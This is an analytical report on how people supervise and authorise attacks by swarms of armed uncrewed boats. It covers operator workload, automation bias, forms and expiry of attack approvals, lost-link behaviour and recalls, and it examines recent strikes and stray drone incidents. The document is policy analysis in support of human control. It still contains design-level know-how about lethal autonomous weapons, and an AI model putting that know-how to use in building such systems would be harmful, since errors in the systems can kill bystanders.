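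Verbruggen lists four ways an operator can influence a group's behaviour. The operator can switch to another set of programmed behaviours, adjust settings such as the distance between members, or steer one member that the others respond to. The operator can also add imaginary objects to the machines' picture of their surroundings, such as a beacon that attracts them or a predator that repels them. All except switching behaviours require the operator to predict a chain of reactions. Engineers created even the programmed behaviours by experimenting with settings until the group did what they wanted.

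Operators struggle to make such predictions because a group's appearance can mislead them. Boats in a neat formation may still be assigning tasks among themselves, and a scattered group may be working well.

A group of boats needs time to settle after an order, and a second order that arrives too soon can make things worse. If a supervisor repeatedly orders scattered boats to gather, they may scatter further. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". Neglect time can therefore also mean the time a supervisor sometimes has to leave the boats alone, even when they seem to need help. Waiting conflicts with the need to stop an attack quickly, so an order to stop should work immediately, without requiring the boats to agree first.

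Radio delays make supervision even harder, especially when reports have to pass through a leader. Verbruggen therefore doubts that swarms suit missions requiring constant control or urgent decisions, which would exclude many military uses.

Her account is strongest for groups whose behaviour emerges from simple rules, and she notes that not every problem affects every swarm. Much of the research she reviewed was done in simulations or laboratories. The OFFSET exercise two years later showed that people could direct many real robots in a difficult setting, but those robots relied on a central dispatcher, so the exercise provides little evidence about groups that divide the work among themselves by agreement.

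### When people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of examining the evidence. A supervisor with this bias may approve an attack because the software labelled a vessel "hostile", or overlook a hostile vessel because the software did not flag it. Verbruggen cites earlier research on people who trust machines too much, and warns that operators may work on "mental autopilot", neglecting doubts and conflicting evidence. She also notes that people can trust a machine too little, so a supervisor might reject a correct warning.

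Approval can become a habit even when the supervisor is conscientious. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations and 98 are right. A supervisor who approves them all without looking will be right 98 times and may not find out about the two mistakes until much later, if at all. Finding them by checking every recommendation for 90 seconds would take two and a half hours. The better the software gets, the less worthwhile checking seems, although each mistake could still kill people.

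Time pressure also encourages supervisors to rely on the labels. A supervisor with 22.5 seconds for each of eight decisions has little choice. Requiring a button press does not solve this, since the supervisor can press the button without having looked at anything but the label.

A supervisor with too little to do can also lose track of events. Verbruggen explains that supervising machines is less tiring than steering them but can be boring, and that a bored operator needs time to understand an emergency before acting. A boat supervisor could face this problem after hours of uneventful patrol, when a contact appears and several boats change jobs at once.

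Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how changes in the size of a drone swarm affect people's accuracy and workload. Their 34 volunteers watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour and rate their workload. The volunteers were less accurate when the number of drones rose by eight from one clip to the next than when it stayed the same. When the number fell by two, their accuracy changed little, but they tended to report a higher workload than when it stayed the same.

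The effects were modest, the task was simple, and the volunteers were not trained operators. Still, the results suggest that a supervisor may be least reliable just after suddenly taking over eight boats from a colleague. Hunt and colleagues also consider it impractical to set one manageable swarm size for every situation, because the limit depends on the task, the controls and the group's behaviour.

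People sometimes catch the software's mistakes. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team of robots that explored tunnels for another DARPA programme, which allowed only one human supervisor. The designers had planned for very little human involvement, but in the first field event the supervisor noticed that robots were reporting objects of the wrong type or in the wrong place. As the fleet grew, the supervisor's workload "increased substantially", until improvements to the display reduced it. The supervisor could catch these errors only because the display gave enough information to reveal them and the job left enough time to check it.

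Navies could measure automation bias directly by inserting false labels into an exercise and counting how many the supervisors approve. Public accounts of the boat trials do not include such a count.

### Four ways to give orders

The way a supervisor gives orders affects how much attention each boat needs. The table compares four arrangements, which navies can combine.

| Arrangement | What the supervisor does | Demand on attention | Main risk |
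|---|---|---|---|
| Steering single boats | Controls a boat's movements, or assigns each boat by name | Grows with every boat | The supervisor neglects the rest of the group |
| Ordering set plays | Chooses a prepared tactic, such as searching an area | Moderate | No prepared tactic fits the situation |
| Setting goals for the group | States the result and the limits, and leaves the plan to software | Low until the plan fails | The software meets the goal in an unwanted way |
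| Handling exceptions only | Waits for software to report a problem | Very low, with sudden peaks | The software does not report the problem, or reports it too late |

OFFSET's commanders could choose robots by name or let the dispatcher choose them. One commander called picking individual robots "not only tedious, but error prone", and said it left no attention for anything else. The team had to pick robots individually when it could not rely on the dispatcher, which might, for example, send a real aircraft instead of a simulated one while people were standing in the launch area. Because manual control became necessary when the situation was dangerous, a navy should not assume that a supervisor can fall back on steering each boat.

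Set plays avoid much of this work. In The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams says that a commander selects a play and can make minor adjustments to it. Verbruggen objects that a play carries the intentions of its designers, which may differ from those of the person using it. She contrasts two American missile-defence systems. Commanders using the naval Aegis system write their own rules before each mission for how it may operate, while operators of the land-based Patriot choose from ready-made modes. A play for armed boats would likewise give people more control if the commander could set its area, duration and permitted targets for each mission.

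One OFFSET commander said that mission plans prepared in advance required little work once launched, but complained that there was no real way to change a plan when new threats appeared. Commanders then had to order separate tactics, which increased their workload again. A system that lets a supervisor set goals for the group would also need to let the supervisor change them during the mission.

In theory, one person can supervise the most boats by handling only exceptions, but the simulation by Cummings and Mitchell shows that the supervisor still loses time catching up on the situation. This arrangement also leaves the software to determine what counts as an exception. If every boat misidentifies a fishing boat as a patrol boat with high confidence, there is no disagreement to report. The arrangement is therefore poorly suited to attack decisions unless the software treats every proposed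 attack as an exception.

### Claims that one operator is enough

Most claims about one operator supervising many vessels are about easier work than approving attacks. In the US Navy's sea trials, a medium USV had to sail for roughly 26 hours on a single input. If preparing that input took half an hour, the formula would give a fan-out of 26 ÷ 0.5 + 1 = 53. That might be a fair estimate for ships crossing an ocean without incident, but a commander couldn't use it to judge how many ships one person could supervise in a fight.

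Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report in *GURU* that their company's software coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. This is the developer's claim, and it concerns how many aircraft the software can coordinate, not how many a person can supervise. In the same design, a person must still approve "consequential actions". If each aircraft proposed one such action and each approval took 90 seconds, the person would need five hours to approve them all.

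In the Joint Staff demonstration, one operator directed three boats, the number the formula gives for 90-second decisions. The match may be a coincidence, because the published accounts do not give the operator's decision times or workload. The boats also faced only one target vessel.

The OFFSET result is the strongest evidence that one person can supervise many robots, but publicity has made it sound more general than it is. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* gives "Absolutely" as the answer to whether one person can do this. Adams was more careful when the university quoted her on delivery drones, calling the work a first step and not "a final solution".

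To show convincingly how many armed boats one person can supervise, navies or makers would need to report how many decisions arrived at once, how long the supervisor spent on each, how many wrong labels the supervisor caught and how many other people helped. Until they publish such results, a cautious planner would assign enough supervisors for the busiest few minutes. In the example with eight boats, each supervisor can make two decisions in three minutes, so the navy would need at least four.

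Even four supervisors might not be enough, because they would have to coordinate. When OFFSET's two commanders shared one group, they divided the town between them and could talk across the room. One said that sharing lowered their workload, but the other said it added work, partly because they had to figure out whether their own orders or their colleague's had caused events near the boundary.

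## Who authorises an attack, and what the record shows

The number of decisions a supervisor has to make depends on how much each approval covers. A commander might let one boat attack one vessel, or let a whole group attack any vessel of a certain type until nightfall. A person has authorised the attack in both cases, but a commander who gives the broader permission cannot know which ships the boats will hit. Officials describing the use of armed boats in exercises and combat rarely disclose what form the approval took.

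### Four forms of authority

Suppose armed boats A, B, C and D are patrolling together, and their software is tracking a vessel, contact 7, which it has labelled "hostile patrol boat". Their commander could authorise an attack in any of these ways.

| Form of authority | What the commander knows when deciding | What the software may still change |
|---|---|---|
| One target for one boat: "Boat A may attack contact 7" | The vessel, its surroundings when a boat last observed it, and which boat will attack with which weapon | Boat A's route, speed and moment of attack |
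| One target for the group: "The group may attack contact 7" | The vessel and its surroundings | All of that, plus which boat attacks, with which weapon and, unless the approval sets a number, how many boats attack |
| A class of targets in an area: "The group may attack patrol boats of this type in this bay until 18:00" | The description, the area, the hours and perhaps the usual traffic | All of that, plus which vessels the group attacks |
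| Supervision with a veto: "The group may attack unless I object" | Whatever the display shows before the time for objecting runs out | Anything the commander has not ruled out in advance |

Approving one boat gives the commander the most information, but if boat A stalls, the commander has to decide again. Approving the group avoids this, because another boat can take over. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a swarm that works this way. A person chooses the target, and the swarm's members then choose which of them will attack. But the commander no longer knows which boat that will be, which could matter to bystanders. Boat A might approach contact 7 across open water, armed with a small missile, while boat D would have to carry a large explosive charge past a ferry.

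Approving attacks on a class of vessel leaves the choice of individual targets to the recognition software, so its mistakes can become attacks. In the earlier example with 200 vessels, four of them hostile, one boat's software flagged about ten harmless vessels. Under a class approval, the boat would treat all of these as permitted targets. An approval to attack a particular flotilla is narrower, but it becomes more like a class approval once the flotilla scatters and the boats have to identify which vessels belonged to it.

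Commanders can also define a class by behaviour. After the US Navy's 2014 swarm trial, Vice quoted Rear Admiral Klunder on what the boats might tell an approaching vessel: "you've come too close and we're now going to destroy your vessel". A rule based on distance alone would also cover a vessel that drifted too close with a broken engine. Brizzolara, who ran the programme, told Vice that there was "always a human in the loop" for an actual engagement. That person could spare the drifting vessel. Brizzolara added that the trial had not focused on rules of engagement and that further details were classified.

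A veto can accompany any of the broader approvals, and its value depends on how long the boats wait for an objection. If they wait 30 seconds and the supervisor needs 90 seconds to examine a contact properly, the supervisor must either object to everything or trust the labels.

The US Navy is developing its own scale. Its Fighting Instructions of February 2026 call for "Delegated Autonomy Levels" to define "what a unit manned or unmanned can do independently", according to Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026). A unit's level will depend partly on how well it can sense its surroundings, work out what matters and act without waiting for headquarters. The same level could mean different things on crewed and uncrewed vessels. A crewed ship acting independently still has a captain aboard who can refuse to fire, while a group of uncrewed boats might have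 only software. A group may also be able to attack by itself in waters where no commander would want it to.

### What can change between approval and attack

In a group, software can pass a job from one boat to another after a person has approved the attack. If the software stores the approval with the job, the new boat receives a permission that nobody meant to give it. The new boat needs separate approval if the software stores the original approval with the first boat.

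This matters more when the boats belong to different countries. In August 2026 US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced plans for Task Force Falcon Strike, Military Times reported. The multinational force will use one-way attack drones above, on and below the sea. If such a force let its boats exchange jobs, one country's boat could act on an approval from another country's officer.

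An approval can also end up attached to the wrong vessel. The software identifies each vessel by a track number, and if contact 7 passes close to a fishing boat, it may swap their numbers when the vessels separate. The approval for "contact 7" would then apply to the fishing boat, and the display might still look normal. To guard against this, the software could keep the image and position that the commander relied on, and require the attacking boat to check that it is approaching the same vessel.

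Sometimes the track is right but the label changes. Suppose boat C gets a closer look and its software relabels contact 7 as a fishing boat, while the other boats' software still labels it a patrol boat. The commander approved an attack on a patrol boat, so the group should hold its fire until the commander has seen the conflicting evidence, even though most of the boats still have the original label.

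One approval can also lead to two attacks. Suppose the commander approves a single attack by the group, and boat A takes the job and then falls silent. Boat B cannot contact A to find out whether it has attacked, sunk or only lost its radio. If B takes over, both boats may attack, and B's explosion could come while another ship is rescuing survivors. If B waits, there may be no attack.

Designers therefore have to choose whether the group risks missing an approved attack or carrying it out twice. They could make each approval usable only once and let only one boat hold it. If that boat were lost, the approval would be lost too, so the group might miss an attack the commander wanted, but it could not carry out two attacks on one approval. A commander who wants two boats to attack can issue two approvals.

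### When an approval should lapse

In this example, the commander uses single-use approvals that expire five minutes after a boat records the image on which the decision rests.

| Time | Event | Status of the approval |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Boat B records an image of contact 7 | None yet |
| 14:02 | The commander approves one attack by boat A | Valid until 14:05 |
| 14:03 | Boat A stalls, and the software passes the job to boat C; boat B records a new image | Lapsed, because the commander approved only boat A |
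| 14:05 | The commander studies the new image and approves one attack by boat C | Valid until 14:08 |
| 14:06 | A small boat comes alongside contact 7 | Lapsed, because the surroundings have changed |
| 14:07 | The small boat leaves | Still lapsed, because people may have moved from one vessel to the other |
| 14:08 | The time limit passes | Would have lapsed now even if nothing had changed |

The five minutes start with the image because the commander's information starts to go out of date then. If all the boats lose sight of contact 7 while it is travelling at 20 knots, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1.2 square kilometres after one minute, 30 after five minutes and 120 after ten. At an average of one vessel per 10 square kilometres, the ten-minute circle would contain about twelve vessels that the boats could mistake for contact 7.

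If one boat keeps contact 7 in view, a mix-up is much less likely, and a designer might let the software restart the five minutes with each new image. But the software would then be extending the approval even though no person had looked at those images. A target that cannot move, such as a dock, could justify a longer time limit, although people and vessels near it still come and go.

An expiry time works without a radio link, unlike an order to stop, because the timer is aboard the boat. Directive 3000.09 requires limits of time and area, but a group of boats also needs its approvals to lapse when the attacking boat, the label or the surroundings change.

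Strict limits take up a supervisor's time. If judging each new image takes 90 seconds, an approval has at most three and a half minutes left when the supervisor gives it. One supervisor can then keep only two approvals valid at a time and has little time for anything else. A navy that finds this too slow may be tempted to set longer limits or approve whole classes of targets instead of adding supervisors.

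### Why one-way attack boats are different

A boat that launches a weapon can follow a vessel for hours without attacking it, so a commander can put off the decision until just before the launch. A one-way attack boat has no launch, and its approach may at first look just like that of a boat going to take a closer look. If it keeps going, the approach becomes the attack, so somebody has to decide in advance how close the boat may get before it needs approval.

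The time left to reconsider an attack shrinks quickly as the boat approaches its target. The Corsair can reach about 35 knots (18 metres a second), according to The Aviationist (2026). At that speed, a commander who needs 90 seconds to judge an image would have to start when the boat was still 1.6 kilometres from the target, although its camera would get a clearer view later. The last 500 metres take 28 seconds. If the video arrives five seconds late, the boat is 90 metres closer than it appears on screen.

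A one-way attack boat is slower than most missiles, and an operator with a working radio link may be able to turn it away until almost the last moment. But the boat still has explosives aboard and has to go somewhere. The US Navy had this problem in August 1944, when it prepared 54 radio-controlled "Apex" boats, operated from 27 control vessels, to blast obstacles off beaches in southern France. Most of the boats near one landing area malfunctioned, and Allied warships had to destroy some that veered towards friendly ships, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack* (2026). Elsewhere, an exploding boat caused heavy casualties on a submarine chaser.

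Designers could partly separate steering from attacking again by adding a detonation lock that only a person can release. But the boat could still ram something. At about 2.2 tonnes fully loaded (TWZ, *Navy's GARC Kamikaze Drone Boat Blew A Hole In Ex-USS Peleliu*, 2026), BlackSea's GARC is heavy enough to seriously damage a small fishing boat.

### The Gulf firing of 2023

On 23 October 2023, during the exercise Digital Talon, MARTAC's T38 Devil Ray, an uncrewed boat, launched several small missiles in the Gulf and hit its target each time. A human operator ashore "made the engagement decisions", according to *Exercise Digital Talon Advances Unmanned Lethality at Sea* (2023), a press release from NAVCENT, the US Navy's command in the Middle East. The operator worked at the operations centre of Task Force 59, a Navy unit that tests uncrewed vessels and artificial intelligence.

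This is one of the clearest official statements about who decided on a live attack from an uncrewed boat. It is especially useful because the attack involved several vessels. NAVCENT says that crewed ships and uncrewed platforms jointly identified the target, and that another uncrewed platform launched the missiles. The operator may therefore have relied on information from one vessel to approve a launch from another.

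Binnie's *US 5th Fleet arms USV with loitering munitions* describes a Navy video in which a missile's camera feed helps guide it to a stationary floating target. The Navy did not disclose whether a person or software guided the missile, whether the operator could call off the attack after launch, or whether the operator approved each missile separately. The organisers had supplied the target and it did not move, so the operator's decision was much easier than it would be in a crowded strait.

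### The sinking of the USS Simpson

In September 2025 the US warship Cooperstown launched four aerial drones and one uncrewed boat against the USS Simpson, a retired frigate, in the Atlantic. The drones and boat carried out three strikes as part of a larger live-fire attack that sank the ship, according to Defense One's *The Navy used drones to sink a retired warship* (2026).

A Navy spokesperson said that people ashore primarily commanded the exercise. One of them, the Robotics Operations Coordinator, monitored the status of each uncrewed system, but the spokesperson did not identify who approved the three strikes. Defense One does not specify which vehicles made the strikes, so the boat may not have struck the ship.

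Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026), a short commentary on the Defense One report, concludes that an "autonomous swarm" sank the Simpson. Defense One describes a "robot formation" coordinated by people on shore, but does not report that the vehicles divided the work among themselves. The attack also involved only one boat, so it cannot be evidence that boats can cooperate.

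The Cooperstown had no robotics specialist aboard. The spokesperson said future missions could benefit from a dedicated officer or liaison and fuller briefings for the ship's operations staff. When people on a ship launch the drones and people ashore command them, each group may assume that the other has checked the target.

### Three boats at Bandar Abbas

On 12 July 2026, three Corsair sea drones struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) calls this the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat, but they had already used Apex boats in 1944. CENTCOM identified the drones and the target but did not disclose who steered the drones, who approved the attack or whether the drones exchanged information.

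According to The Aviationist, an unnamed US defence official told USNI News that CENTCOM had conducted the operation directly, without using the Navy or Task Force 59. This suggests which headquarters was responsible, but not what its approval covered. *Kamikaze Drone Boats Used By U.S. In Combat For The First Time* (Altman, 2026) reports that Rob Lehman, co-founder of the Corsair's maker, Saronic, declined to discuss the boat's missions in the region.

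The video of the attack does not show whether the boats cooperated. Its clips show them approaching individually, and two appear to show the same dock, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, US uses sea drones in combat in Iran strikes* (2026). Naval News' *CENTCOM Deploys Saronic Corsair USV Against Iranian Submarine At Bandar Abbas* (2026) notes that the boats came in at different angles. Boats following preset routes could have produced the same footage. The clips also do not establish how close together in time the boats arrived.

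One clip comes from a Corsair's own camera during its final approach. The boat then blew up, so it almost certainly transmitted the footage before the explosion, and someone ashore could have been watching. The footage does not prove that anyone was steering the boat or could have stopped it.

According to Sandboxx's *Firm behind Navy drone which took out an Iranian sub* (2026), the Corsair can operate by itself, as part of a swarm or by remote control, with a person making some decisions, such as when to use its weapons. It can also reportedly navigate without communications or satellite positioning, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. Neither article establishes which of these advertised abilities the Corsairs used at Bandar Abbas.

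Any of these arrangements is plausible for this target, because a maintenance facility cannot move and the midget submarine in the video was on a gantry. A commander could have selected the facility long before launch, and the boats could then have steered themselves to it without choosing a target. But people could have come near the dock in the meantime, and CENTCOM has not disclosed whether anyone checked for them just before impact.

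### The strike on the USS Peleliu

Five days later the US Navy used a GARC against the USS Peleliu, a retired amphibious assault ship, off Hawaii during the multinational exercise RIMPAC 2026. The boat belonged to Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 32, whose commander, Sarah Weinstein, wrote that it was "incredible to watch my team execute with precision", according to Defense News' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). She did not describe what the team did during the attack.

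Press accounts disagree about how many boats attacked and how the Navy controlled them. An unnamed source told TWZ that two GARCs were present but only one attacked, using Anduril's Lattice, a "full autonomy package". Cosentino (2026), in *USVs and missiles take center stage at RIMPAC 2026 SINKEX*, goes further and says the boat operated "fully autonomously", but gives no source. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Deploys Ukraine-Style Kamikaze Sea Drones During Pacific SINKEX* (2026) reports two attacking boats and calls them "Navy-piloted". The Maritime Executive describes the unit "driving" one boat into the ship while a second filmed.

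The descriptions of control may be compatible. According to Defense News, operators can drive a GARC manually or give it a target to follow by radar, and they can control the boats singly or as a swarm. A sailor could have steered the boat towards the Peleliu and left the final approach to software. "Full autonomy package" may also refer to what the software can do, whether or not the Navy used all of it.

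The exercise did not require software to choose a target. According to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Partner Nations conduct SINKEX during RIMPAC 26* (2026), people had selected the Peleliu in advance, and the Navy conducts such sinkings only after surveying the area for people, vessels and aircraft. The release does not mention the drone boats. If one boat attacked while the other filmed, planners could have assigned those jobs beforehand, so this split is not evidence that the boats cooperated.

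### Ukraine's boats

Ukraine has far more combat experience with armed USVs than the United States. In August 2025 Reuters described Ukraine's boats as "primarily remote-controlled", whereas it said the United States was aiming for a fleet that can move in swarms without human command. Reuters also reported that the Ukrainian boats had effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet, so a navy can evidently achieve a great deal with remote control.

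Ukraine unveiled an upgraded strike boat in October 2025 (Lukatsky and Gatopoulos, 2025, *Ukraine unveils upgraded sea drone for Black Sea strike missions*). Ukrainian boats still make one-way attacks, but they can now also launch missiles and aerial drones and carry ground robots for landings, according to *Ukrajinci iznenadili i proizvođače oružja*, on the Croatian news site tportal. The article describes Ukraine's level of coordination as unprecedented, but people could achieve that by directing several units, without the boats dividing any work among themselves.

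In a 2026 operation, a Magura boat carried small attack drones towards Crimea, where they reportedly struck equipment belonging to two Russian radar systems. TechRadar's *Ukraine hits Russian Crimea targets with unmanned ship carrying FPV drones* attributes the claim to a Ukrainian special unit. The drones were "first-person view" models, each normally flown by a pilot using its camera feed. Permission to sail the boat to the coast could therefore be separate from permission for each drone to attack. Spets Techno Export, a Ukrainian company that promotes the Magura, describes the boats as remotely operated. The published account of the operation does not cover who approved the drones' targets or whether software guided any of the drones in their final approach.

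On 12 September 2026 Ukraine's navy announced what it called the first battle between uncrewed boats. Military intelligence units detected a Russian boat, and a Ukrainian Sargan-3000 carrying a heavy machine gun on a remote weapons station destroyed it, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'First-ever battle' — Ukrainian naval drone destroys Russian unmanned boat in Black Sea* (2026). The newspaper could not verify the claim. A remote weapons station lets a person fire from a distance, but the published account contains no information about who fired, whether software helped aim the gun, or how the Ukrainians established that nobody was aboard the Russian boat.

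## What the boats do when contact is lost

A supervisor can veto an attack or recall a boat only if the message reaches the boat. Every uncrewed boat therefore needs a "lost-link behaviour", a programmed response for when the radio link with its operator fails. At 35 knots, a boat travels about 1.1 kilometres for every minute the link is down.

### Why links at sea fail

Many radio signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth eventually blocks them. A common rule of thumb gives their maximum range in kilometres as 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂), where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. A ship with an antenna 20 metres up can reach a boat with one 2 metres up at about 24 kilometres, but the range between two boats with 2-metre-high antennas is only about 12. Waves can block a low antenna for a few seconds, and a headland can block it for much longer.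 Heavy rain weakens some satellite signals, and other transmitters, including an enemy's jammers, can overpower the signal.

Satellite links can reach boats beyond the horizon, but a single fault can cut off every boat at once. In August 2025, a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, left two dozen US Navy test boats drifting off California for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on internal Navy documents. A boat that kept moving at 35 knots after losing contact would travel about 65 kilometres in an hour.

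Starlink had also performed poorly in tests that April, because controlling several boats and aerial drones at once used a lot of data. A link may therefore be weakest when the group is largest. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Reuters that Starlink's benefits outweigh the risk of an outage. His view is easy to accept for boats that stop when the link fails.

A veto can fail because the link is slow, even if the link never breaks. Suppose a boat announces that it will attack in 60 seconds unless the supervisor objects. If the announcement takes 10 seconds to arrive, the supervisor takes 45 seconds to decide, and the objection takes 10 seconds to get back, the veto arrives 5 seconds too late.

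When no objection arrives, the boat's software cannot distinguish the supervisor's agreement from a failed link. To address this, the control station can send a regular "heartbeat" signal, and the boat switches to its lost-link behaviour if the signal stops. If the station sends one every ten seconds and each has a 10% chance of being lost, a boat that reacted to a single missed signal would raise about 36 false alarms an hour. Waiting for three misses in a row would cut that to about one every three hours, but the boat would take about 30 seconds to react to a real failure and could travel 540 metres in that time. In practice, lost signals come in clusters, for example in high waves, so false alarms would be more common than this.

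### Stop, return or carry on

In the US Navy's 2014 trial on the James River, the boats would go "dead in the water" if they lost communications, according to Brizzolara, the programme manager, quoted in De Luce's *US Navy to deploy armed, robotic patrol boats* (2014). The Navy chose one of the simplest behaviours, which the table compares with other possibilities.

| Lost-link behaviour | Danger to other shipping | Danger to the boat's owner | Danger to the mission |
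|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | A low, dark boat drifts into traffic | An enemy may capture it | Jamming ends the mission |
| Return | The boat crosses traffic unsupervised, perhaps with explosives aboard | It may lead an enemy to its base or endanger the people there | The group loses a boat even if the link soon recovers |
| Hold position | The boat is an obstacle, and drifts when its fuel runs out | A boat that stays in one place is easier to find and attack | The task has to wait |
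| Finish the unarmed task | Nobody can correct a navigation error | The owner cannot call the boat away from danger | Its findings may arrive too late |
| Finish an approved attack | People or vessels may have come near the target | The owner answers for an attack it could not stop | The boat may destroy a target that no longer matters |
| Destroy itself | The explosion may harm people nearby | The owner loses the boat | The boat's part in the mission ends |

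A boat that holds position uses its engine to stay in place, while a stopped boat drifts with the wind and current. Even at one knot, it drifts about 44 kilometres a day. It also endangers other boats in its group, as in the July 2025 collision with a stalled boat off California.

To return or hold position, a boat must know where it is. Jamming that cuts the link may also disrupt satellite positioning, and spoofing can send a returning boat to the wrong place. A boat can stop without knowing its position, so stopping is a sensible last resort when the other behaviours fail.

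Designers can combine behaviours. For example, a boat can hold position for ten minutes, then return if the link has not recovered. They can also set different behaviours for different tasks. A boat mapping the seabed could safely finish its survey in open water, but in a busy harbour approach it might do better to stop outside the shipping lane.

Finishing an approved attack after losing contact is easiest to justify when a person has chosen a fixed military target and the approval expires soon. Attacking a moving vessel is much harder to justify, because the attack depends on the boat's software still following the right one. Pentagon policy does not let a semi-autonomous weapon pick new targets by itself after losing its link.

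### Armed boats adrift

On 5 June 2026, four armed Ukrainian boats that had lost contact with their operators exploded in and near Romanian waters. At 06:20, Romania's maritime coordination centre reported a floating object near Berth 78 in the port of Constanța, according to *MApN* (2026), a defence ministry account carried by the state news agency Agerpres. The object was one of the boats. A floating pollution barrier had caught it about three nautical miles inside the harbour entrance, opposite a liquid bulk terminal, according to *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (2026) in the trade publication The Maritime Executive.

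At 09:54 Ukraine told Romania that it had lost control of four boats and that they were set to self-destruct. The one in the port exploded at around 10:30, after security forces had cordoned off the area. Another exploded off the port while the Coast Guard watched, and two more exploded about 145 kilometres east of Constanța, according to Ghita and Trandafir's *Drone explosion/Nicusor Dan* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

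The Ukrainian Navy and Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, both blamed Russian electronic warfare. The Navy's statement, which Rennolds (2026) quotes in *Ukraine says sea drone that exploded in Constanta veered off course*, mentions only one boat, but the Romanian government says Ukraine confirmed losing four.

The two governments also gave different impressions of the warning. A Ukrainian foreign ministry spokesperson said the Navy had warned Romania "in advance", according to Kostina and Mazurenko's *Romanian authorities say Ukraine lost control of four maritime drones* (2026). The warning came about half an hour before the explosion, but more than three and a half hours after the sighting in the port. Romania has asked Ukraine to report such losses immediately.

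Early warning matters because a stray boat is hard to find. President Dan said ordinary radars do not detect such small craft, so he could not say what route this one had taken into the port (Agerpres, *President Dan says sea drone self-destructed in Constanta is new technology*, 2026). Authorities searched for other boats by helicopter and evacuated more than 1,300 people from beaches (McGrath and Ghirda, *No one hurt in maritime drone explosion at a Romanian Black Sea port*, 2026).

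Self-destruction prevented the four boats from drifting for weeks with live explosives, but it caused an explosion in a civilian port. Romania's defence minister has asked Ukraine to program its boats to destroy themselves in a safe area. To do that, a boat must know reliably where it is, and it may have lost its position along with the link. A timer works without a position. At one knot, a boat would take more than three days to drift 145 kilometres, so a timer of a few hours would usually go off before a boat lost that far out reached the coast. However, the timer could still go off beside a passing ship or destroy a boat whose link was about to recover.

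Dan described the boat in the port of Constanța as part of a "set of four", Radio Moldova reported. Ukraine lost control of all four, so sending several boats did not prevent this, and they ended up scattered across about 145 kilometres of sea. It is not clear from the published accounts whether the boats had been sharing information with each other.

Other boats have turned up with less explanation. On 20 March 2026, an AEGIR-W made by the American company Sierra Nevada Corporation washed ashore at Ünye in northern Turkey. Navy specialists found it still operational and carrying a warhead, towed it about four kilometres out and blew it up. It was the fifth out-of-control USV on Turkish shores since September 2025, according to Yaylali's *US-made naval drone with active warhead washes up in northern Turkey* (2026), which does not identify the boat's operator or explain how it got there. In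 May, two fishermen found a six-metre boat with 100 kilograms of explosives off the Greek island of Lefkada. The dock worker who towed it in guessed that it had hit rocks in bad weather and lost its satellite positioning, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr in *Εξουδετερώθηκαν τα εκρηκτικά του drone που βρέθηκε στη Λευκάδα*.

A drifting boat's nationality can remain in dispute. In December 2025 Romanian divers destroyed a boat drifting 36 nautical miles off Constanța. Romania's navy identified it as a Sea Baby, a Ukrainian type, but Ukraine's security service said it had not lost any, according to Dumitrescu's *Sea drone detected in Romanian territorial waters not ours, Ukraine says*. In August 2026 a Romanian F-16 fired on another drifting boat near a gas platform. An outside analyst thought it was probably Russian and might not have carried an explosive warhead, according to Digi24's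 *Drona maritimă de lângă Neptun Deep*. A country that finds such a boat has to treat it as armed until someone inspects it.

### When a group splits

A failed link may split a group in two instead of cutting off one boat. Suppose boats A, B and C pass one side of an island while D, E and F pass the other, and the two halves can no longer exchange messages. The software in each half may then reassign the missing boats' jobs, so that both halves send a boat to the same vessel. The two halves may also hold different information. If one half relabels contact 7 as a fishing boat, the other cannot receive the update.

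Methods for reaching agreement do not necessarily cover a loss of contact. The mathematical analysis by Paine and colleagues assumes that every boat is always linked to every other, directly or through other boats. This is reasonable for a small group on a river, but once a group has split in two, the analysis no longer shows how the whole group will behave. Verbruggen cites research concluding that, in most situations, operators cannot expect reliable communication with every member of a swarm. She also cites researchers who think it may be difficult to abort a mission if a swarm starts acting dangerously.

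Any boat that can still reach both the commander and the boats that have lost contact can relay orders. This extends the commander's reach around a headland or over the horizon, but a relayed order may arrive late. If the commander orders "continue" at 14:00 and "return" at 14:03, a boat that receives the earlier order last could resume its mission. Numbering the orders prevents this, because the boat can ignore any order with a lower number than one it has already received.

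The boats must also be able to check that a relayed order came from their commander, since an enemy might forge one. Because a forged approval could get people killed while a forged recall would waste a mission, a cautious design might let boats relay recalls but accept approvals only directly from the commander.

### A recall that reaches four of six boats

Suppose that at 14:00 a commander approves an attack on an enemy ship by six one-way attack boats, A to F. The boats are 8.6 kilometres away and, at 35 knots, will arrive at 14:08. At 14:03 boats E and F pass behind a headland and lose their links. At 14:04 the ship's crew surrender, and the commander recalls all six boats. A, B, C and D acknowledge the order and turn back, but E and F do not reply.

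What E and F do next depends on their programming, and the rule that protects the ship's crew also helps an enemy who jams communications.

| Rule after losing the link | What E and F do after the recall | If an enemy jams all six and the commander still wants the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the approved attack | Hit the surrendered ship at 14:08 | All six attack |
| Stop at once | Stop behind the headland soon after 14:03 | All six stop |
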